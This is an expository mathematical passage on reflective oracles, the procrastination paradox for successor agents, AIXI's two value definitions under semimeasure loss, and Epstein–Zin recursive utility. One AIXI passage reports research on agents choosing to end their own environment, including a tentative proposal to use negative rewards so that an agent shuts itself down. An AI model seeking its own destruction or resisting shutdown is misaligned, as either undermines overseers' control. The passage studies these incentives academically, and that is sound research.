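The oracle must be able to answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. Consider a program D that queries the oracle on whether D's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, D always outputs 0, and if it always answers 0, D always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, D outputs 1 half the time, which puts its probability exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. This is the solution v = 1/2 of the earlier equation v = 1 − v.

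The Knaster–Tarski theorem does not apply here because D reverses the order, so a higher probability of the answer 1 leads to a lower probability of output 1. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) instead uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle exists. Kakutani's theorem applies to maps that assign a set of permitted outputs to each input. Roughly, it requires the inputs to form a compact convex set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, and each set of outputs to be non-empty and convex. The map must also have a closed graph, which means that limits of permitted input–output pairs are themselves permitted. Under these conditions, some input is one of its own permitted outputs.

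For D, let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle must answer 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 if x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2, it may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, including 1/2, so x = 1/2 is a fixed point. Without this interval, the permitted answer would jump from 1 to 0 and the map would have no fixed point. The full proof applies the theorem to all programs and thresholds at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also proves existence this way.

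*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. The program may never be able to determine how close they are. It follows that reflective oracles cannot be used to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one reflective oracle exists, but there can be several. Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the oracle always answers 1, M always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. An oracle that always answers 0 is also consistent, as is one that answers 1 half the time. M's probability of outputting 1 can therefore be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not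 determine which.

### Asking the oracle about the button

The paradox needs two programs, A(i) and B(i), for each step i. Let a(i) be the probability that A(i) outputs 1, meaning that agent i presses, and b(i) the probability that B(i) outputs 1.

The first program, A(i), queries the oracle about B(i + 1) with threshold 1 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If b(i + 1) is below 1, the answer must be 0, so agent i presses. If b(i + 1) equals 1, the oracle may return either answer, so agent i may press, wait or choose at random. The agent loses nothing by waiting if a later press is certain, so this rule looks reasonable.

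The second program, B(i), should output 1 if A(i) or B(i + 1) does. If it ran the later programs in turn, it would never halt when nobody presses the button. It therefore uses the oracle to find the binary digits of the probability that "A(i) or B(i + 1)" is true, and outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. For a probability of 0.75, which is 0.11 in binary, it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4. The program needs two digits on average.

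Now suppose that b(i) is below 1 for some i. B(i) is true whenever B(i + 1) is, so b(i + 1) is also below 1. Agent i must then press, which makes b(i) equal to 1, contrary to the assumption. Every b(i) is therefore 1.

This places no restriction on the agents. When b(i + 1) = 1, agent i may wait, and if every agent waits, the equation for each step is b(i) = b(i + 1), which 1 satisfies. The oracle is reflective and every agent follows its rule, yet each agent assigns probability 1 to a press that never happens. If no agent presses, any constant b solves these equations, but a constant below 1 would make the agents press. They can therefore all wait only if b is 1 at every step, which is as far as possible from the true probability of 0.

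### The least solution, given the presses

Suppose we require b to be the least solution given the agents' actual presses. The result below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

We first consider agents that do not randomise. Once we fix which of them press the button, iterating from 0 gives b(i) = 1 exactly when agent i or a later agent presses it.

If nobody presses, b is 0 everywhere, so every agent has to press, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that only agents 3 and 10 press. Then b(12) is 0, so agent 11 has to press too. The same argument applies after the last press in any finite list, so there must be infinitely many presses. This is because each agent's goal counts only its own press and later ones.

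If a pattern has infinitely many presses, b is 1 everywhere and each agent may press or wait, so the pattern is consistent. For example, the only agents to press could be 1,000,000, 2,000,000, 3,000,000 and so on. The least solution therefore guarantees a press, but the first one can come arbitrarily late.

If agents randomise independently, b(i) in the least solution is the probability that at least one agent from i onwards presses. The earlier argument still shows that this must be 1. Suppose agent i presses with probability 1/(i + 1), starting with agent 1. The chance that none of the first n agents presses is 1/(n + 1), which is still 1 percent after 99 agents but approaches 0, so this pattern is consistent. If agent i presses with probability 1/2ⁱ instead, the chance that nobody ever presses is about 0.29, so the pattern is inconsistent.

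The order of calculation matters. Suppose agents wait whenever they are free to, and we start from 0 and update a and b together.

| Round | a at every step | b at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The planned presses raise b to 1. The agents then drop their plans, but b stays at 1 because its value at each step keeps it at 1 in the step before. A higher b lowers a, so the joint operator is not monotone, and starting from 0 does not lead to a least solution. We have to fix the presses first and then calculate b.

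If agents always wait when they can, no pattern of presses is consistent with the least solution. Each agent presses exactly when no later agent does. If agent 5 presses, no later agent may press, but then agent 6 has to, because no agent after it does. If no agent presses, every agent has to. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a paradox with the same structure, an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue.

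### The right value, but no press

An agent can also fail to press when its value function is correct. Let V be the highest probability with which the agent can get the button pressed. It satisfies

V = max(1, V)

where the first entry is for pressing and the second for waiting. Its only solution among probabilities, 1, is the true value, because the agent can press at once. But waiting also has the value 1, so a policy that always waits is greedy, and its own chance of success is 0. Choosing the least solution does not help, because there is only one.

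The missing condition concerns the remainder left after unrolling the equation n times, which here is the expected value the agent could still collect after n steps. Suppose rewards are non-negative, V is finite and there is no discounting. As n grows, the reward already collected approaches the policy's actual value, so a greedy policy is optimal exactly when the remainder approaches 0. Dynamic programming researchers call a policy equalizing if its remainder approaches 0.

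If the agent always waits, the remainder is 1 at every step. If the agent presses with probability 0.01 at each step, the remainder after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0, so the policy is optimal. If the agent presses with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the remainder approaches 1/2, so the agent has only a 1/2 chance of ever pressing, even though every choice is greedy.

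The earlier argument about minimum costs shows that an agent that minimises non-negative costs doesn't need this extra condition.

Sometimes waiting one more step is always strictly better than stopping, as it was for the agent whose prize grew while it waited. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game in which the player can quit and take the money won so far. A naive calculation can assign an infinite expected value to never quitting, although a player who never quits never collects anything. Suppose the player starts with 1, and each further round triples the winnings with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the game with nothing. A plan to quit after ten rounds has an expected value of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a plan to quit after eleven has an expected value of about 86. A player who always prefers one more round is certain to lose everything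 eventually. No policy is optimal in this game, whereas the agent with the button does have an optimal policy, which is to press it.

### Can the agent be made to press?

The simplest remedy is a finite chain of successors. If agent 100 is the last, b(101) is 0, so agent 100 presses, and every earlier agent that waits is right to expect a press. The first agent can choose any whole number as the length of the countdown, but its successors must then keep to it. In the ladder of theories above ZFC, the countdown limits how often the agent can rewrite itself.

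A commenter on the workshop report asks for a weaker condition, that some particular version of the agent has done the checking behind each decision. The commenter imagines a reliable predictor that tells an agent it is about to take a certain action. If the agent takes only safe actions and knows this, it can conclude that the action is safe, and then take it. The prediction would justify any action, because nobody has checked whether the action is safe.

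*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses an earlier version of the problem, in which someone keeps putting off washing the dishes. One solution in the paper is to assume that if you do not do something now, you never will. In the paper's formal example, a sender has to get one bit of information to a receiver using messages that may not arrive. Under this assumption, the sender transmits the bit in every round. The button agent would likewise press the button at once. But the assumption can be false, and an agent that makes it will also act now when waiting would be safe and more efficient.

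Discounting gives the agent a reason to press without any false assumption. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation becomes V = max(1, 0.9V). Waiting is then worth 0.9 and pressing is worth 1, so the greedy policy presses. More generally, it helps if utility is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly.

Discounting also lets an agent using the consistency waterfall trust more of its successor's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares consider the claim that a new plan has at least as much total discounted utility as the default. If the claim is false, a finite calculation can refute it, because after enough steps the remaining utility is too small to make up the difference. The agent can therefore trust a successor's proof of such a claim, provided the utilities and discount factors are computable and rational.

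However, discounting changes the goal, since the original agent did not care when the press happened. Discounting may also fail if the reward for pressing grows over time. If pressing the button is worth 20 percent more at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, pressing one step later is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as pressing now, so the agent again prefers to wait at every step. Some people would also reject continuity in principle, for example if they think that a civilisation that lasts forever is much better than one that lasts any finite time, however long.

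Another suggestion is that an agent should press because its successors might make mistakes. Whether this works depends on the mistake. If there is a 1 percent chance at each step that a mistake destroys the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses, just as it would if it discounted future rewards. But if each successor tries to press and fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that the next n successors all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. A later press is still certain, so the current agent still has no reason to press. And if agents that intend to wait press by accident 1 percent of the time, one of them will eventually press the button, after 100 steps on average, even though none intends to.

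Finally, the paradox matters even though no real agent has infinitely many steps and nobody will ever observe an infinite delay. In the logical version, the agent has a finite proof at the first step that a press will come, and it acts on this false conclusion immediately. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a realistic way to reason about the physical world, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions. They also note that the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. If the world may end without warning and the agent's model leaves this out, the agent can wait until it is too late to press.

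## Two definitions of value for the universal agent AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. It can learn any computable environment, although no computer can run it exactly. It always assigns some probability to its world ending. Its value function has two seemingly interchangeable definitions that lead to opposite choices when the world may end.

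### The missing probability

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A history lists all the actions and percepts so far. An environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

AIXI considers every lower semicomputable environment, meaning one for which a program can produce rising estimates that converge to its probabilities. Each environment starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments start with more weight. When a percept arrives, AIXI raises the weights of the environments that made it likely and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture.

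The mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1, which makes it a semimeasure, because a program can produce some percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, since it would solve the halting problem, so the mixture has to include them. Suppose a mixture contains only two programs, with equal weight, and one outputs a 1 next while the other outputs nothing more. The mixture gives the percept 1 a probability of 1/2 and every other percept a probability of 0, and the missing 1/2 is called the semimeasure loss.

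*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

### Counting rewards at the end or as they arrive

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare two definitions of a policy's value. Let γₜ be the discount applied to the reward rₜ at step t, where all the γₜ add up to a finite number, and let P(h) be the probability of history h under the policy. Apart from a constant factor, the definitions are:

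Iterative value = the limit, as m grows, of Σ P(h) (γ₁r₁ + ... + γₘrₘ) over histories h of length m

Recursive value = the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, ... of Σ P(h) γₜrₜ over histories h of length t

The iterative sum for m includes only histories that last at least m steps. If a history ends after five steps, the sum for every larger m omits it, along with its five rewards. The recursive value weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, whether or not the history continues afterwards.

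In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever without further reward. Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ₁ is 1/2. The recursive values are 0.5 and 0.005, so the recursive agent chooses the first action. For the iterative value, no history that starts with the first action has a second step, so the sum is 0 for every m above 1, and the limit is 0. The second action still has a value of 0.005, so the iterative agent chooses it, and would do so however small ε was.

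A constant risk has a more drastic effect. Suppose each percept arrives with probability 0.9 and carries a reward of 1, and the weight on rewards starts at γ₁ = 1 and falls by 10% with each step. The table shows both sums after m steps.

| m | Iterative | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 4.67 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.74 |
| Limit | 0 | 4.74 |

The iterative sum rises while rewards accumulate, then falls as fewer histories survive. Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever, but the definition does not divide by the probability of survival. A policy therefore has an iterative value of 0 if the agent following it is certain to die eventually. If this is true of every policy, they all have the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

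Hutter originally defined infinite-horizon AIXI with the iterative value. According to Leike and Hutter, this definition is a natural adaptation of game-search methods, in which a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and evaluates the result. It causes problems only because semimeasures allow the sequence to end early.

In general, the recursive value exceeds the iterative value by the expected discounted reward in histories that end. If the environment is certain to continue, the two sums are equal for every m.

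### Why the recursive equation has one bounded solution

Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + ... be the total discount weight from step t onwards, and suppose it is always positive. Dividing the remaining discounted reward by Γₜ gives a value W between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, it satisfies

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) Σ P(e | h) [γₜr + Γₜ₊₁W(he)]

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, r is the reward in e, and he is the history after the policy's action and that percept.

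Unrolling this equation n times leaves a remainder of at most Γₜ₊ₙ/Γₜ times the largest absolute value of W. Since the discounts have a finite sum, Γₜ₊ₙ approaches 0 as n grows, and so does the remainder. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution. The same bound applies to the difference between two solutions if the agent always takes the best action.

With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the ratio Γₜ₊ₙ/Γₜ is 0.9ⁿ, as in the earlier contraction argument. The result also covers cases where no single contraction factor below 1 works at every step. For example, if γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), then Γₜ = 1/t. One application of the operator may shrink a difference at step t only by the factor t/(t + 1), which approaches 1 as t grows. But the ratio after n steps is t/(t + n), which approaches 0 as n grows.

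The division by Γₜ is needed to rule out extra solutions. Without it, the equation becomes U(h) = Σ P(e | h) [γₜr + U(he)]. If the environment is certain to continue, adding any nonzero constant c to U gives another bounded solution. After division, the constant becomes c/Γₜ, which grows without limit, so the requirement that W be bounded excludes it.

The iterative value does not solve the recursive equation when a history can end after rewards have been received. In Leike and Hutter's example, the equation gives the first action its reward of 1 plus a future worth 0, but the iterative definition gives it a total of 0. The two values differ because the definitions describe different objectives, not because the equation has too many solutions. Only the recursive definition gives the expected discounted reward.

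The iterative value has its own recursion, which multiplies each reward by S, the probability that the history then continues forever. S satisfies S(h) = Σ P(e | h) S(he), but so does the function that is 0 everywhere. The intended S is the greatest solution that never exceeds 1, as with the safety objectives discussed earlier.

### Which value can a program approximate?

Since rewards are not negative, looking one step further ahead can never lower the recursive sum. Running the mixture's programs for longer can only raise the estimates of the mixture's probabilities. A single program can do both and so approach the sum from below, as in the calculation of a least fixed point.

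To find the value after a given history, the program must also divide by that history's probability, which it can likewise approximate only from below. The ratio of two rising estimates can move up and down, but it converges. The recursive value is therefore limit computable, like some reflective oracles. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any ε above 0, there is a limit-computable version of recursive AIXI whose value is always within ε of the best possible.

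Running the programs longer raises the estimates of the iterative value, but extending the horizon can lower them, because more histories end. If an estimate is low, either the environment has ended or its program needs more time to produce the next percept.

Leike and Hutter base a proof on this difficulty. They build a mixture with a large weight on an environment that sometimes shows the agent a signal encoding a number n. The agent can then take a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, or choose an action whose rewards depend on a computation. For example, the environment could run program number n on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give a reward of 1 each time the program halts. If the program fails to halt on some input, the agent receives no further percepts and the environment ends.

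The iterative value of this gamble within that environment is 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 otherwise, even if the first failure comes after a million payments. Leike and Hutter choose the weights so that the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore determine whether program n halts on every input, which no limit-computable procedure can do for all n. A recursive agent has an easier task because, if the first failure comes late enough, the discounted payments before it are worth more than 1/2 at every step, so the agent can gamble without knowing whether the program will ever fail.

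Leike and Hutter prove this negative result only for a specially constructed universal machine, the computer that determines the mixture's weights. The result also requires an infinite horizon. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, near-optimal agents are limit computable under both definitions. If the agent already knows that it is in a computable environment that is certain to continue, and the discounts are computable, a program can calculate a near-optimal policy outright.

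Exactly optimal behaviour is harder, because the agent must determine whether two actions have the same value. Leike and Hutter also prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable under either definition. If it were computable, there would be a computable environment that predicts AIXI's actions and gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI follows its policy, but a reward of 1 forever after any other action. AIXI would learn to expect 0 from its own policy. But this environment has positive weight in the mixture, so the expected value of deviating would stay above a fixed positive number, and AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy.

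Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value mainly because it allows near-optimal agents to be limit computable. They argue that an ideal agent that cannot be approximated in this sense is useless as a guide to practical research. A more direct reason is that the iterative agent does not maximise expected reward, as their two-action example shows.

### The cost of counting an ended world as 0

Martin and colleagues show that, under the recursive definition, ending has the same value as moving to a permanent state with a reward of 0. This 0 follows from leaving the missing histories out of the sum, so no one has to write it into the objective.

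If an environment is certain to continue, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the environment can end, the constant counts only while the agent survives, so it changes the value of longer-lasting policies more.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment that illustrates the effect. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are discounted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has value 1, and always choosing the risky one has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = 2/3. The table shows how these values change if we add a constant to both rewards but still count the ended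 world as 0.

| Constant | Safe and risky rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

When the constant is below −1/2, the risky policy is better. With a constant of −3, it is better partly because it soon ends the negative rewards.

Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to end its world immediately. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would itself be dangerous.

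A designer can avoid this dependence by adding an explicit final state and choosing its reward. Adding a constant to all rewards, including that one, then doesn't change which policy is best. But the designer has to decide how good or bad an ending is, because the Bellman equation doesn't determine it.

AIXI's estimate of the danger also falls the longer it survives. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one ends with probability 0.1 at each step and the other never ends. At first, the estimated chance of ending at the next step is 0.05. After 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous environment has fallen to about 0.11, and the estimate to about 0.011. This happens even if the dangerous environment is the real one, because the agent can only observe that it has survived.

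Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of ending approaches 0 along the path it actually takes. It can still estimate that other actions would be fatal. For example, if it never steps off a cliff, its survival gives it no evidence about whether the fall would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match the chance of death. They propose interpreting the loss instead as a sign only that some of the agent's predictors have stopped making predictions, in which case the world may continue but the agent does not know how.

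The semimeasure then stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. This set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Suppose the total reward can range from 0 to 2, and a semimeasure assigns probability 0.6 to a total of 1 and leaves the other 0.4 unassigned. The expected total can then be anything from 0.6 to 1.4, depending on how a distribution assigns the remaining 0.4.

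Wyeth and Hutter value such a prospect with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that does not require probabilities to add up to 1. For a non-negative total reward f and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to ∞

In the example, ν(f ≥ b) is 0.6 for 0 < b ≤ 1 and 0 for b > 1, so the integral is 0.6. This equals the lowest expected total in the credal set, as it does for all bounded rewards in Wyeth and Hutter's setting. An agent that maximises the integral therefore maximises its worst-case expected total.

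If rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the recursive value. The two interpretations differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of the risky policy by 2/3 to 4/3, so the risky policy is now better than the safe one.

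Another option is normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percepts so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, the risky action then yields 2 with certainty. The next table compares the four treatments.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count (iterative) | 1 | 0 |
| An ended world pays 0 (recursive) | 1 | 2/3 |
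| The worst possible continuation (Choquet) | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 (normalised) | 1 | 2 |

The Choquet integral also removes the dependence on an added constant. If we add the same number to every possible reward, the worst continuation changes by that number too, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. Adding −1, for example, changes the values in the perilous environment to 0 and 1/3, which match the recursive values in the earlier table because 0 is now a possible reward.

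Wyeth and Hutter extend the method from sums of rewards to other utility functions on histories. They require the function to be continuous, as the discounted utilities in the button problem are. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy even if the prize for waiting never exceeds 1, as when the prize at step t is 1 − 1/t.

If the utility function is also non-negative and lower semicomputable, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the highest achievable Choquet value is lower semicomputable. Lower semicomputability is stronger than limit computability because every estimate is a guaranteed lower bound. The standard value that counts death as 0 generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative.

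The practical gain is limited. Updating on a history involves a division, which often destroys lower semicomputability, although the agent can avoid the division by maximising the undivided value. Leike and Hutter's near-optimal agent needs only limit computability, so lower semicomputability does not directly improve their result. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be a better answer.

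## Recursive utility: caring about one's own future utility

Both of AIXI's values are sums of rewards, so any recursive equation for them can be checked against the sum. Many models in economics have no such sum. They define a person's utility today through what she consumes today and the utility she will have tomorrow:

U(c₀, c₁, c₂, ...) = A(c₀, U(c₁, c₂, ...))

Economists call the function A an aggregator. The form goes back to a 1960 paper by Tjalling Koopmans. If A(c, u) = c + γu, utility is the ordinary discounted sum of consumption. Sargent and Stachurski also list the Leontief aggregator, min(c, γu), which has the same structure as the discounted safety equation and makes the utility of a life equal to its lowest discounted consumption in any period.

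*On Aggregators and Dynamic Programming* distinguishes two ways of arriving at such an equation. Koopmans began with axioms about which streams of consumption a person prefers, and derived a utility function with this recursive form. Other economists start with the aggregator, use the recursion to define utility, and look for conditions under which some utility function satisfies the equation.

### The Epstein–Zin formula

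The most widely used defining recursion of this kind comes from a 1989 paper by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Economists have applied it to asset prices, taxes, pensions and climate policy. It is

V = [(1 − γ)cᵖ + γ m(V′)ᵖ]^(1/p), with m(V′) = (E[V′ᵏ])^(1/k)

Here c is current consumption, V′ is the still uncertain utility at the next step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The quantity m(V′) is a certainty equivalent, the sure level of future utility that the person considers as good as the uncertain one. The exponent k equals 1 minus her risk aversion. Suppose V′ is 50 or 150 with equal probability. The average is 100, but the certainty equivalent is 75 if k = −1 and about 54 if k = −9.

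The exponent p, which is below 1, determines how readily she gives up consumption at one date for more at another. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures this willingness. It is 2 if p = 1/2 and 1/2 if p = −1. The formula applies only when p and k are nonzero, but it has a limiting form when either is 0.

If p and k are equal, raising both sides to the power p gives Vᵖ = (1 − γ)cᵖ + γE[V′ᵖ], which is an ordinary Bellman equation for Vᵖ. Standard discounted utility is therefore the special case in which a single parameter sets both attitudes. Epstein and Zin's formula separates them, but in general it does not reduce to a simple sum.

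### A life that is worth nothing because it will be worth nothing

Suppose consumption is always c and nothing is uncertain. With p = −1 and γ = 0.9, the equation becomes

1/V = 0.1/c + 0.9/V

so V = c. A person who consumes 100 forever has a utility of 100. But as future utility approaches 0, so does the value of the formula, and by the usual convention it equals 0 there. V = 0 is therefore a solution too. If tomorrow is worthless, no amount of consumption can make today worth anything, and the same is true tomorrow.

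The table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly when c = 100.

| Rounds | From 0 | From 1 | From 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 917 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.8 | 153 |
| 50 | 0 | 66.2 | 100.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Each round shrinks the gap between 1/V and 1/c by a tenth, so V converges to c from every positive starting value. Only a starting value of 0 fails to converge to c, because V then stays at 0.

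Each round of iteration also adds one period to the beginning of a finite life, with the starting value as the utility at its end. Guo and He (2016), in *Recursive Utility with Investment Gains and Losses*, point out that a positive final utility therefore stops mattering as the life gets longer. But if a modeller assigns the dead a utility of 0, every life has a utility of 0, however long it lasts.

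This happens only when the elasticity is at most 1. With p = 1/2, a future utility of 0 still leaves 0.01c today, so 0 is not a solution. Guo and He exclude the zero solution because positive consumption should have positive utility, and because iteration from a positive starting guess never leads to it. But the guess has to be positive in every state. Suppose there are two states, each of which can lead to either, and risk aversion is at least 1. Any gamble that might yield 0 then has a certainty equivalent of 0, so if the elasticity is at most 1, a single zero in the starting guess makes both values 0 after one iteration.

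For non-negative rewards without discounting, the least solution was the true value, and iteration from 0 converged to it. Here the least solution is 0, and the greatest solution is the sensible answer.

Sargent and Stachurski prove that if consumption is positive in each of finitely many states and the process can get from any state to any other, there is exactly one strictly positive solution, and iteration converges to it from any strictly positive start. They cannot rely on the operator being a contraction. In the example above, it multiplies a very small V by about 1/0.9, so it pushes small values apart. Replacing V with 1/V solves the problem in that example, but a similar change of variable can fail when consumption is uncertain.

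Proofs in this field often use the shape of the operator instead. In the example, the graph of the operator rises from 0 more steeply than the diagonal and then bends downwards, so it crosses the diagonal once.

### How fast consumption may grow

If consumption grows by a constant factor g at each step, utility is a multiple of it, V = xc, and the equation becomes

xᵖ = (1 − γ) + γgᵖxᵖ

This has a positive solution only if γgᵖ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and p = 1/2, utility is infinite if consumption grows by about 23 percent or more per step. With p = −1, if consumption shrinks by 10 percent or more per step, low future consumption reduces utility to 0.

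Borovička and Stachurski (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, extend this test to uncertain growth. They replace g with a risk-adjusted long-run growth factor G. To find it, one takes the certainty equivalent of total growth over n steps, converts it to a rate per step, and lets n increase. The test value is

Λ = γGᵖ

Their theorem assumes that the state driving consumption growth stays within a compact set, such as a finite list of states, and that neither p nor k is 0. If Λ is below 1, there is exactly one solution other than the trivial one at zero, and iteration converges to it from any positive start. If Λ is 1 or more, there is no such solution. With finitely many states, G is r^(1/k), where r is the spectral radius of a matrix in which each entry is the probability of a transition times the expected value of the growth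 factor to the power k.

The test depends only on long-run growth, so temporary fluctuations around a steady trend do not affect whether utility exists, but persistent risks do. In Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's well-known model of consumption, G falls from 1.00045 to 0.99964 as risk aversion rises from 7.5 to 12.5.

*Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in Lₚ* (2020) gives a similar necessary and sufficient condition for people whose patience varies over time. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) covers people who also choose how much to consume, and combines present and future as Epstein and Zin do. Under its assumptions, it proves that each stationary policy has exactly one utility function and that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution in a suitable class.

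### Two levels of fear

The compactness assumption excludes many models economists use, because shocks in them can be arbitrarily large. Christensen (2021), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, shows that recursive utilities in such models may not exist or may not be unique.

One of his examples is a published model of economic disasters that arrive at a changing rate h. The elasticity is 1, and the unknown is w = k ln(V/c). There are two solutions of the form w = a + bh. With illustrative numbers, the equation for b is

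b = 0.1 + 0.4b/(1 − b)

and both 0.2 and 0.5 satisfy it. If risk aversion is above 1, k is negative and a higher w means a lower utility. The larger solution therefore describes a more fearful person, whose utility falls more steeply as disasters become more likely. Her extra fear today rests only on the extra fear she will have tomorrow.

Iteration from any b below 0.5 converges to 0.2. Iteration from 0.6 gives 0.7 and then a value above 1, where the expected value in the formula is infinite. The slope of the right-hand side is 0.625 at the lower solution and 1.6 at the higher one, so only the lower one is stable.

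Christensen proves a general version. He calls a solution stable if a linear approximation to the operator at that solution has a spectral radius below 1. If the operator is convex, as it is here, a stable solution is the smallest one and no other is stable, while if the operator is concave, a stable solution is the largest. In the disaster example, the smallest solution is the one with the smallest w, which gives the highest utility when k is negative.

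If a modeller caps the disaster rate at any finite level, the model has exactly one solution. In another of Christensen's examples, the volatility of consumption growth has no upper limit and there is no solution with a finite average, but capping the volatility again produces exactly one. Numerical calculations usually use a finite range, so a program can return a single well-behaved utility function for a model that has two or none.

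### Approaching from below and above

Surplus solutions also appear when consumption is constant and certain, if utility may depend on the date. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, give the example of a person who always consumes 1. For every A ≥ 0, the equation has the solution

Vₜ = (1 + Aγ⁻ᵗ)^(1/p)

With A = 1, p = −1 and γ = 0.9, utility falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.26 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty, although consumption never changes. With p = 1/2, it starts at 4 and rises without limit. As in the endless chain of positions, each value is justified only by a more extreme one at the next step.

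Montrucchio and Stanca exclude these solutions by requiring the ratio of utility to consumption to stay between two positive bounds. Let R be the certainty equivalent of the next step's consumption divided by current consumption. They assume that the certainty equivalent is monotone and behaves well under limits and changes of scale, and that expected consumption does not grow too fast for every discount factor. Their results for solutions within the bounds are then:

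- If the elasticity is below 1 and R always exceeds γ^(1/|p|) by some fixed margin, there is a greatest solution.
- If the elasticity is above 1 and R always stays below γ^(−1/p) by some fixed margin, there is a least solution.
- In either case the solution is unique if the certainty equivalent is also order concave and, when the elasticity is above 1, R never comes arbitrarily close to 0.

Order concavity requires that when one prospect is never worse than another, the certainty equivalent of a mixture of the two is at least as large as the same mixture of their certainty equivalents. Epstein and Zin's certainty equivalent satisfies this for anyone who is not risk-seeking.

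For γ = 0.9, the limits on R are the same as those found above for constant growth, a decline of 10 percent and a rise of about 23 percent. But R must stay within these limits at every step, while Borovička and Stachurski's test concerns only the long run. This requirement is stricter, but the theorem allows unbounded consumption and covers people who distrust their own probability estimates.

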